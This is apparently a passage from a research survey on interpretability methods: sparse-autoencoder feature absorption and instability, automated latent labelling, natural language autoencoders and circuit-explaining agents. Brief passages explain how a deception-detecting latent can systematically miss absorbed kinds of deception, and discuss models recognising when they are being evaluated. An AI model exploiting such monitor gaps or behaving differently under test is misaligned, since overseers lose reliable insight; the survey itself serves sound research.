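3. Collect the words that the probe gets right but on which all those latents are silent.
4. Use ablation to estimate which latent matters most for naming the first letter of each such word. Count an absorption if that latent points at least slightly in the probe's direction and its effect is clearly larger than any other latent's.

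The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words the probe gets right. It probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where the general latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has moved the letter information to another token. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, extended the measure to cover partial and shared absorption in every layer.

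Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Absorption was more common in SAEs with fewer active latents and in those with larger dictionaries. Both results follow from the arithmetic, since tighter sparsity makes merging more valuable and a larger dictionary has room for more word-specific latents like the one for "short". The gaps become more common as the reward for sparsity gets stronger, which is direct evidence that the reward causes them.

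Relaxing the sparsity reward doesn't solve the problem. SAEs with many active latents tended to have first-letter latents that missed few words but fired on many wrong ones. The best first-letter latents came from SAEs with about 25–50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second, and even these did worse than the probe. More training data doesn't reliably help either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens, and those trained on less data often had less absorption.

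### Splitting, and when it is harmless

In feature splitting, the general latent disappears altogether. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of punctuation. A small SAE may have one latent for all punctuation marks. A larger one can have separate comma, full-stop and question-mark latents, each of which includes the shared "punctuation" direction. Every mark then needs only one active latent, and a general latent would add a second without improving the reconstruction.

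Splitting is often only a change of resolution. In another Gemma-2-2B SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". A probe that could use both latents recognised L words much better than a probe limited to one. The user must check two latents instead of one, but each does what it appears to do, and the finer division is more useful for some purposes.

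Splitting can still mislead someone who reads the dictionary as a list of the model's concepts. The model may use "punctuation mark" as a single concept even though no latent in the larger SAE represents it, so a missing general latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the general concept.

Absorption is worse for anyone who relies on one latent. Suppose a company monitors a model with a latent that seems to detect deception, but more specific latents have absorbed some kinds of deception. The monitor will always miss those kinds. Looking through the inputs that activate the latent won't reveal this, because the missed cases aren't among them, and a label written from those inputs will probably be too broad. A good average score doesn't rule out the problem either, since a detector that catches 95% of cases may miss a random 5% or may always miss the same few kinds, which is much more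 dangerous if those kinds matter most. Adding a second latent worked for the letter L, but it is less likely to help when the exceptions are spread over many specific latents. Finding the gaps requires testing the detector on cases where it should fire.

### Merged features

An SAE may also merge unrelated features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes that occur in every combination. Six latents can describe all nine coloured shapes, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one active at a time. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length 1, this lowers the sparsity penalty from 2 to 1.41, as before. The nine-latent dictionary has a "blue square" latent but none for "blue" or "square", even if the model represents colour and shape separately.

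The number of merged latents needed grows quickly. Ten colours and ten shapes need 100 merged latents but only 20 separate ones, so this kind of merging is mainly a problem in large dictionaries. Separate features give a smaller dictionary, but the SAE objective favours merged ones because it penalises only active latents.

### A sparsity budget that is too small

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studies a different source of mixing. The SAE mixes features because this lets it reconstruct more with the few latents it may use. Mixing doesn't make the SAE any sparser, because its sparsity budget is fixed.

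They generated artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were present on average, and trained an SAE that could use only 5 latents at a time. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the 50 correct directions and the same limit. The correct SAE has to leave out about six features on a typical input. The trained one reduces its error by adding to each latent a little of the features that tend to occur alongside it and subtracting a little of those that tend not to. For example, if French poetry and Harry Potter rarely appear together, the "French poetry" latent might include a small negative amount of the "Harry Potter" feature.

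Training moves towards these mixtures even if it starts from the right answer. In a smaller example with an average of two features present, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started the SAE at the correct directions with a budget of 1.8, and training moved it away from them. They also proved that when the budget is too small, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction error. A budget that was too large also caused mixing but left many latents intact, whereas one that was too small damaged every latent.

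Researchers commonly compare SAEs by reconstruction error at equal sparsity and choose the one with the lower error. In this experiment, that rule rejects the correct dictionary because the reward for brevity makes the incorrect one score better.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that most commonly used SAEs have too few active latents. Nobody knows the right number for real models, so they look for the number at which the latents' directions overlap least. This method finds the true number on artificial data, and on Gemma-2-2B it agrees with the number at which single latents best identify known concepts. Both tests assume that the model's activations are sums of distinct features, with a typical number present at once. If that is only roughly true, there may be no exactly right number of active latents.

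### Dictionaries of different sizes

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a canonical set of features. Leask and colleagues take "canonical" to mean unique, complete and atomic, where an atomic feature is one that doesn't break down into simpler ones. They tested completeness by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, a method they call stitching.

If adding a latent from a larger SAE improves a smaller SAE's reconstruction, the latent brings new information. If adding it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already represents that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so the team used the cosine similarity between latents' directions as a guide. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2 small, latents from the larger SAE mostly brought new information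 if their cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". When it is active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error is 0.59 higher than when it isn't, while the larger SAE's is only 0.29 higher. So the smaller SAE is missing something the larger one captures, and doesn't just represent the same features more coarsely.

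To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions of another SAE's 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four for each direction. It broke the latent for Albert Einstein into parts related to science, fame, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

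This shows that many latents in a large SAE share recognisable components, but not that the language model assembles "Einstein" from them, because the meta-SAE has its own reward for sparsity. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so a latent may contain something specific to Einstein that the components leave out.

### Two runs with different seeds

Even at a fixed size, the dictionary depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder weights gave the same pairing and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

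Paulo and Belrose found that separate training runs on the same model shared only 42% of latents for an SAE with about 33,000 latents in Pythia 160M, and 30% for one with 131,000 latents in the much larger Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of these latents were hard to interpret, but some had clear and accurate descriptions, so a single run can miss features that a researcher would have found meaningful.

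Paulo and Belrose think the runs disagree because the training objective has many local optima, and different starting points lead to different optima. A tight limit on active latents does not seem to be the cause, because the runs agreed less when it was relaxed. Paulo and Belrose also doubt that absorption is the main cause, since it becomes less common as more latents are active. The form of the sparsity reward does matter, because SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs at similar sparsity. But the alternatives stay hidden mostly because researchers tend to train one SAE and report its latents, much as circuit researchers report the result of one search.

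Some of the disagreement may come from too little training. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of latents that closely matched the reference's rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million, but reconstruction was already close to the reference's after 5 million. An SAE can therefore reconstruct well before its latents have settled. Too little training can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs still disagreed after training on 8 billion tokens each.

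### The same region with different axes

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied which latents fail to reappear by training 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counting how often each latent of one SAE had a close match in the others. The average was about 75%, but few latents were near it. Most reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The 75% figure is not comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because the model, dictionary size and matching rule all differ.

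The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions more often referred to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Switching off unstable latents also had much less effect on the reconstruction and on the model's predictions than switching off stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents to make up for their rarer activity.

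Although the unstable latents differed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of activation space. To see how this can happen, suppose that some activations lie in a plane, and one of them is 2 units east and 1 unit north of the origin. One SAE has east and north latents, and reconstructs this point with activations of 2 and 1. Another has northeast and southeast latents, and reconstructs it with activations of 2.12 and 0.71. Both use two latents and neither makes an error. One latent can't replace two, and no latent in one SAE closely matches a latent in the other, because the cosine between neighbouring directions is only 0.707, right at the usual threshold for a match.

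These explanations are rivals at the level of single latents but agree at the level of the plane. A researcher who wants to know which region of activation space a model uses for a task may not care which axes the SAE uses. But a researcher who names the northeast latent and builds an account around it has chosen between equally good descriptions by accident. In GPT-2, however, the unstable latents span about 60% of the available dimensions by one measure, so the regions from two runs would overlap considerably by chance.

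Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the latents from many runs and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, its reconstruction was nearly as good as a standard SAE's, so choosing stable latents need not reduce accuracy much.

### What a unique dictionary would require

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs give nearly the same directions and nearly the same activations on each input, apart from the order and sign of the latents. They prove that stable directions don't guarantee stable activations. In the example of the plane, if every run finds all four directions, the directions are perfectly stable, but one encoder can still represent the point as east plus north and another as northeast plus southeast.

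According to their analysis, four conditions together make an SAE nearly identifiable:

- The reconstruction error is low.
- The training data cover the activations densely.
- Latents that are active together point in sufficiently different directions.
- Latents occur in varied enough combinations, so that no two always appear together.

For the third condition, they require that a combination z of latents and its reconstruction Dz have nearly the same length:

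(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

where D is the decoder matrix and δ is small. This has to hold for the latents active on any two observed inputs taken together. Checking every possible combination would be hopeless, but checking the observed ones is feasible. They report that two modified SAEs built on this analysis reconstruct activations better than standard TopK SAEs and are more stable.

The fourth condition excludes the natural description of "short", which has separate latents for "short" and "starts with S". In its exact form, the condition requires that for each latent there can be two inputs that share only that latent. But any two inputs that share the "short" latent also share the "starts with S" latent. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a dictionary that keeps both, though it might cover one in which absorption has already happened. All runs could then agree on a "starts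 with S" latent that misses "short".

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives a similar result from the training objective itself. In an optimal dictionary under the L1 penalty, no latent fires only when another specific latent fires. A "short" latent that fires only alongside an S latent breaks this rule. So even a standard SAE that solved its training problem perfectly would split or absorb such a hierarchy.

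Dorrell also shows that widening the dictionary keeps refining the categories until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent. If every latent's direction has length 1, the activations in an exact reconstruction of x must add up to at least ‖x‖, and a single latent pointing at x reaches that minimum. With no limit on width, the dictionary that minimizes total activation is therefore a list of the data's distinct directions. The minimum description length rule would exclude such a dictionary because the list is so long, but the SAE objective doesn't penalize dictionary size.

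The theory describes ideal solutions and doesn't account for the limits of real encoders. Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfied the theory's conditions on their training dataset, but increasingly failed them as the data became less similar to it. An SAE's behaviour on unfamiliar text may therefore differ from what the theory predicts.

### When two latents are the same

All these counts depend on what counts as a match between two latents. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, November 2026) compares three criteria: the latents point in the same direction, are active on the same inputs, or change the model's output in the same way when removed.

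Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the first two kinds of similarity can disagree completely. Latents with identical directions may never be active together, as when a general latent splits into pieces that all add the same direction on different inputs, and latents that always fire together may have perpendicular directions. If the rest of the network responds linearly, the third kind of similarity is the product of how closely the activations agree and how closely the latents' effects on the output line up. In that case, latents that are rarely active together can't count as having the same effect, however similar their directions.

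Most of the seed and size comparisons use directions, which is often reasonable. Leask and colleagues found that the two kinds of similarity were closely related in GPT-2 small for latents with a cosine above 0.5. But absorption can stop a latent from firing on particular inputs without changing its direction. Two S latents could therefore pass as the same feature even though only one fires on "short".

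Suvorikova and colleagues propose a method that divides each latent's total squared activation among the latents of the other SAE, so a latent can have more than one match. Suppose one SAE has separate latents for "starts with S" and "short", the other has absorbed the S direction into its "short" latent, and the word "short" accounts for 5% of the total for the first SAE's S latent. In their idealised model, the method assigns 95% of that total to the other SAE's S latent and 5% to the absorbing latent. One-to-one matching would show only the main pair. In a full dictionary, thousands of other latents can also receive shares, so real results will be less tidy.

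### Repairs

Matryoshka SAEs are the best tested of the designs meant to prevent absorption. Bussmann and colleagues arrange the latents in nested groups and require each group to reconstruct the activations using only its own latents. The loss is the sum of the groups' reconstruction errors.

Suppose the S latent is in an early group and the "short" latent is in a later one. On "short", the early group has to reconstruct s + h by itself. Its squared error is ‖h‖² = 1 if the S latent fires and ‖s + h‖² = 2 if it doesn't, so absorption now raises the early group's error. When the S latent fires, the later latent needs to add only h. This protects against absorption only if the general latent is in an earlier group than the latents that might absorb it.

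On artificial data with parent and child features, a standard SAE's parent latent was inactive whenever a child feature was present, while the Matryoshka SAE's remained active. Karvonen and colleagues then compared seven designs on Gemma-2-2B. With large dictionaries and a typical number of active latents, the Matryoshka SAEs were best on five of the eight tests, including the one for absorption, and their advantage grew with dictionary size. Their reconstructions were slightly worse, so a researcher who judged SAEs only by reconstruction at equal sparsity would have chosen a different design.

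Reducing absorption doesn't make the latents reproducible. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, take the nesting further by giving every latent its own place in a fixed order. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known directions. The first two columns give average cosines after matching, and the third gives the rank correlation between the learned order and the true one:

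| SAE | Agreement between seeds | Agreement with the true directions | Agreement with the true order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The Matryoshka SAEs were no more consistent between seeds than the standard ones. The standard SAEs also matched each other more closely than they matched the ground truth, so they must have shared some mistakes, and a latent that reappears in every run may still be wrong.

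The artificial data suited ordered SAEs, because some features were always more common than others and the method's theoretical guarantee assumes such a ranking. The benefit was smaller on Gemma-2-2B. Ordered SAEs put their latents in a more consistent order than Matryoshka SAEs did, and their leading latents were more stable, but their full dictionary of 4,096 latents was less stable.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the SAE by giving latents a parent and letting a child fire only when its parent does. Dorrell's theory rules out this arrangement for a standard SAE. But firing together isn't enough to make two latents parent and child. In one Tree SAE, a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", had a child that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". The concepts are unrelated, but the pair satisfied the rule because the parent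 fired weakly on those words. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept, and train for this with a layered loss similar to the Matryoshka one.

Tree SAEs reportedly match or beat earlier designs on absorption, splitting and merging, and find many more meaningful parent-child pairs. However, the gate is limited because each latent has only one parent. "Short" is both an adjective and a word that starts with S, and neither category contains the other. If the parent of the "short" latent is the adjective latent, the gate does nothing to keep the starts-with-S latent active, and only the layered loss discourages absorption.

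## How automated labelling reduces a component to one description

Even a dictionary free of splitting and absorption is only a list of directions, so someone still has to work out what each latent responds to. A single layer often has tens of thousands of latents, so researchers leave most of this work to language models. These models usually produce one label per latent, a phrase or a sentence long.

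### From activations to a label

The standard pipeline has three steps:

1. Run the network over a large collection of text and save the passages on which the latent is most active.
2. Show those passages to a language model, with the activating words marked, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give the description to another language model, the simulator, which predicts how active the latent will be on each token of some text. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.

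In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) trace this approach to Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who used GPT-4 in 2023 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons got a label that scored 0.8 or higher, where 1 is perfect.

Researchers now use the same steps for SAE latents, usually with newer models writing the labels, and have added other ways to score the labels. Detection and fuzzing replace the predicted activations with a yes-or-no judgement about whether a text activates the latent. Other tests compare how active the latent is on texts that fit the label and texts that don't. The strictest tests switch the latent on and check whether the model's output changes as the label implies. Most automated scores are still correlational, according to Feldhus and Kopf.

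In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) write the procedure as a formula. The chosen label is

E* = argmax over E of the average of corr(a(x), â(x, E)),

where a(x) lists the latent's real activations on the tokens of text x, and â(x, E) lists the simulator's predictions from label E. The argmax returns only the top scorer. If one label scores 0.81 and a quite different one scores 0.80, the output is the first label alone, although a new sample of texts could easily reverse the order.

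### What each step discards

Selecting the top passages discards weaker activations, and with them any evidence that separates labels only at that level. Suppose a latent responds to the word "shall", most strongly in contracts. Here are its activations on a few texts, along with the predictions from two possible labels:

| Text | Real activation | "Obligations in contracts" | "The word 'shall'" |
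|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant **shall** pay the rent | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The supplier **shall** deliver the goods | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Both parties **shall** sign | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| We **shall** overcome | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| **Shall** we dance? | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Three unrelated texts | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

If the sample contains only the three contracts and the three unrelated texts, both labels lead to the same predictions and score 0.997. Adding the two mid-range texts lowers the score for "obligations in contracts" to 0.85 and for "the word 'shall'" to 0.93.

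A third label, "the word 'shall', especially in contracts", does better than either on all eight texts, scoring 0.99 if the simulator uses it to predict 10 in contracts and 5 elsewhere. It only ties with the other two on the narrower six-text sample, so an instruction to keep the label short would favour cutting it down, even though it is the best of the three. Asking for longer labels wouldn't be enough, because a labeller given only contracts has no basis for mentioning anything else.

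Asking for one description discards minority patterns. If 17 of the 20 top passages are contracts and three are recipes, "contract language" fits most of them, and missing the recipes probably lowers the score only slightly. The labeller could instead choose a broader label that covers both, such as "instructions", but that would also cover many texts that don't activate the latent. Feldhus and Kopf report that language models often write labels that are too broad in this way.

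The score can also fail to distinguish a correct label from one that describes a correlated property. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that the OpenAI team acknowledged this from the start, and that such a label may fail when the data change. A good score may also partly reflect the simulator's guesswork, and it can miss the gaps that feature absorption leaves.

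### Labelling each group of passages

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) presents a method that allows more than one label for each neuron or latent. The method samples 1,000 excerpts evenly from the top 1% by average activation, including many ranked well below the handful of top passages usually used. A second model converts each excerpt into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro then writes a label for each group from the 20 excerpts in it with the highest activation.

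Earlier work had marked one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's labels for it include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

To score a label, Kopf and colleagues generate texts that fit it and compare the component's activity on them with its activity on control texts. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every fitting text activates the component more than every control text does. The comparison method for GPT-2 XL is the 2023 pipeline, and for the other models it is a newer method that also considers a component's effect on the output.

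| Components | Best of PRISM's five labels | Average of the five | Single-label method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The first column favours PRISM, because the best of five tries will usually beat a single try even if the labels are no better. In a control experiment in the same paper, the team gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, and the best of five still scored 0.65, about the same as the single-label method with the correct neuron. PRISM's 0.85 is well above that, so it seems to find at least one good label for many of these neurons. The evidence of an advantage is weaker for SAE latents. Neither column measures whether the five labels *together* account for more of a component's activity than one label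 does, which is the main reason to want several.

It is also hard to tell from this work how often components have several meanings. Kopf and colleagues measure the variety of a component's meanings by how similar its five labels are. This ranks components on a continuous scale but doesn't sort them into those with one meaning and those with several. PRISM generates five labels even for components with only one meaning, though those labels should be nearly alike. The labels for Gemma latents were the most alike, and variety didn't consistently rise or fall with depth in the network.

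One co-author labelled the clusters for six components by hand, without seeing the model's labels. The co-author's ratings of variety correlated strongly with the automatic score, but the labels sometimes differed. For one neuron with many meanings, the co-author wrote "separation" and "encryption" where the model wrote "recollection" and "personal experiences". So clustering doesn't remove the ambiguity, since a person and a model can still summarise the same group of passages differently.

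PRISM comes closer than most of the circuit experiments to testing whether a limit on length hides something, because extra descriptions appear when the limit is removed. But it also changes the sampling, so we can't tell how much each change contributes. Most of the extra descriptions aren't rivals in themselves. A neuron can respond to both quantities and personal experiences, and the two descriptions conflict only if somebody presents "quantities" as the whole account.

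### When the reference label is wrong

Once a database holds one label per latent, other researchers may treat those labels as correct answers. Li and colleagues did so when they trained language models to write labels directly. They inserted a latent's direction into a model in place of a word and trained the model to output that latent's label from Neuronpedia, a public database. For latents outside the training set, they used GPT-4.1-mini to score how closely the model's labels matched Neuronpedia's.

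They then examined 100 new labels that the judge had given the lowest possible rating:

| Main source of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| The database label was ambiguous or wrong | 43.5% |
| The latent was active too rarely to describe well | 18% |
| The judge made a mistake | 11% |
| The trained model made a genuine error | about 27% |

One latent was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Its label in the database was "technical language about computation". The trained model correctly described it as phrases that express a contrast, but the judge gave this description a zero because it did not match the database label.

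The table covers only the worst disagreements, so it doesn't mean that 43.5% of all the database's labels are poor. But another result suggests that the problem extends further. Across all the held-out latents, the database labels had an average simulator score of 0.433, compared with 0.456 for labels from the best trained model. The gap is small, but the database labels were treated as the correct answers, so they should have scored higher.

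An ambiguous label, one that fits only some of the examples, may mean that the latent has several meanings. It could just as well be a careless summary, and the error analysis doesn't distinguish the two. A model trained on these labels will also learn to give one label per latent, because each latent in its training data has only one.

### Explanations in free text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a single activation, the network's state at one token, in a few short paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They start with two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, reads an activation h and writes a text z. The other, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to recover h. Training rewards the pair for reducing

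‖h − ĥ(z)‖²,

where ĥ(z) is the reconstruction. Nothing in this objective requires z to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the team first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting away from that style. The finished NLAs recover about 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

The explanations contain some information about the model's state. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the explanation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, edited a few related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two results to the model's activation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

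The texts also contain a lot of confabulation, meaning claims that can be shown to be false by checking the model's input. For example, the NLA's explanation of a passage about Korean historical records included a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers recommend reading the explanations for themes and checking important findings by other means, as they did.

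They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more harm on average than removing false ones, but removing false claims related to the passage did more harm than removing unrelated ones. This may be why confabulation persists. The name of the wrong chronicle still points the reconstructor towards Korean history, so it can earn a reward.

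In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The input text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims. Even so, a language model that saw only the explanations could answer classification questions about the input with 79–86% accuracy. When Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs of their own, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic reported a flat rate for its Claude models. An unsupported claim can still describe the activation accurately, because the network may represent a guess about something the text never states. But the guess may instead come from the verbalizer, and this measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

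A true but partial explanation can also receive no reward. Lek and colleagues give an example in which the activation is equally likely to point east, west, north or south, always with length 1. The squared distance between opposite directions is 4, and between perpendicular ones it is 2. With no explanation, a reconstructor that guesses "east" has an average error of (0 + 4 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2. With the explanation "east or west", the average is (0 + 4)/2 = 2, and no other guess does better, so the explanation receives no reward even though it rules out half the possibilities.

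This is an extreme case, because the two remaining candidates cancel out. If the explanation narrows the options to east or north, the reconstructor can output north-east and reduce the error to about 0.59. So the objective rewards an explanation that leaves two possibilities open only if it shifts the average. Flow-NLA, an alternative from the same team, rewards the text for helping to recover the activation from a noisy copy, where ruling out candidates is useful even if the average doesn't change. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

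### Rival readings of the same activation

Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation, not that the text describes it correctly. Their most useful example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA explanations mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the team made the test prompts more realistic. Steering the model towards or away from awareness also changed the explanations as expected. The team concludes that NLAs can detect awareness the model doesn't express.

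But as Šekrst and Geld point out, a state that tracked how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would respond in the same way. These experiments don't distinguish between "the model believes it is being tested" and "the model registers an artificial prompt" as explanations of the activation. Testing the model on artificial-looking prompts from real users, and on realistic prompts that it has good reason to think are tests, might distinguish them.

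A verbalizer may also work out the surrounding text from the activation and comment only on that, without describing anything else the model represents. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests NLAs on twelve models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The explanations included the word at 14–27% of positions. Copying the text can't account for this, but a verbalizer could perhaps guess the word from the hints.

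### Agents that propose several hypotheses

An agent can go further than a labeller by choosing its own experiments. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, by Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and explains the components of circuits that researchers have already found. It can inspect attention patterns, patch activations, write new prompts, and use the logit lens, which reads an intermediate state as if it were the model's final output. In each round, it studies the latest results, lists three to five plausible hypotheses, and plans the next experiments.

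The agent took an average of 4.5 rounds per component, so it would have listed roughly 13 to 22 hypotheses for each, counting repeats. Its final output is one concise description with a summary of the evidence for it. Dropping the other hypotheses is reasonable where an experiment has refuted them, but someone who reads only the final description can't tell whether a hypothesis was refuted or fitted every result and was still left out.

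Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's answers with six published circuit analyses. A judge, GPT-5, matched each answer to one of the published descriptions for that circuit. The answer counted as correct if the component belonged to the group with that description. Each circuit had two to seven descriptions to choose from, so random matching would often be right for the circuit with only two.

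Suppose the agent's experiments support two roles for a head, but the published analysis names only the first. The agent gets full marks for giving just the first role and none for giving just the second. Giving both can't raise the score above full marks, and it scores nothing if the judge matches the answer to the wrong description. Even if the published role is wrong, the agent scores best by giving that role alone.

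Some published roles are questionable. An earlier study called one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 texts from a large general collection. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. That is still too often to be an accident, so the label has some basis, and it may be more accurate on the earlier study's IOI prompts. Either way, a label such as "attends to the previous token in some contexts" would have been better, although it is longer and leaves open what the head does the rest of the time.

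Agreement with a published answer can also come from memory. When asked directly, Claude listed the heads of the IOI circuit and their roles without running any experiments. The agent's accuracy fell sharply when the team replaced most of the experimental results with noise, so it wasn't relying on memory alone. But a simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and wrote its description in one go, did about as well as the agent. Either the agent's search for alternatives added little, or the scoring couldn't detect what it added.

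As an alternative, the team proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, well above random groupings. On three of those tasks, the best automatic grouping scored higher than the experts'. Picking the best of many runs favours the automatic systems, but the result is still a reason not to treat the published grouping as the only good one. The test measures only how well the heads are grouped, so it can't show whether a description of what they do is right.

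### A benchmark with known answers

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoid doubtful reference answers by using small transformers that researchers trained to follow known programs. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 circuits with 163 components. For each component, the agent has to choose one of five broad categories and describe its role, and then say what the whole circuit does. Their own agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervention. They ran it with four language models:

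| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of description (0–1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Circuit's task identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of test plans (0–2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The category scores are less impressive than they look, since always choosing the most common category would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions were much weaker than the categories. Newer models would probably do better on all of these measures.

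In a sample of 17 components, nearly all the hypotheses from the three stronger models followed from the agent's observations. Tests that didn't address the hypothesis and code that crashed caused more failures than ungrounded hypotheses did. GPT-5.4 planned the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed. If three hypotheses in a row are unsupported, HyVE keeps the last one as a tentative explanation, so its answer can include an untested or even refuted hypothesis.

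In one circuit that flags spam, the first MLP layer detects individual keywords such as "offer". The labelling agent proposed instead that the layer combines information from earlier words. It planned to test this by disrupting the layer and checking whether performance fell. Performance should fall under either hypothesis, so the test could support the wrong one without distinguishing it from the right one.

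Final accuracy doesn't reveal this kind of weakness. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It identified the circuit's task 77% of the time, the same rate as HyVE with the same language model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

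The team also tried HyVE on a ten-component arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model with redundant routes and backup heads. Human raters judged eight of HyVE's descriptions correct when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, six with GPT-5.4 and one with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini often treated a component's correlation with the answer as proof that the component caused it, an easy mistake to make when the logit lens shows the answer in components that barely affect the output.

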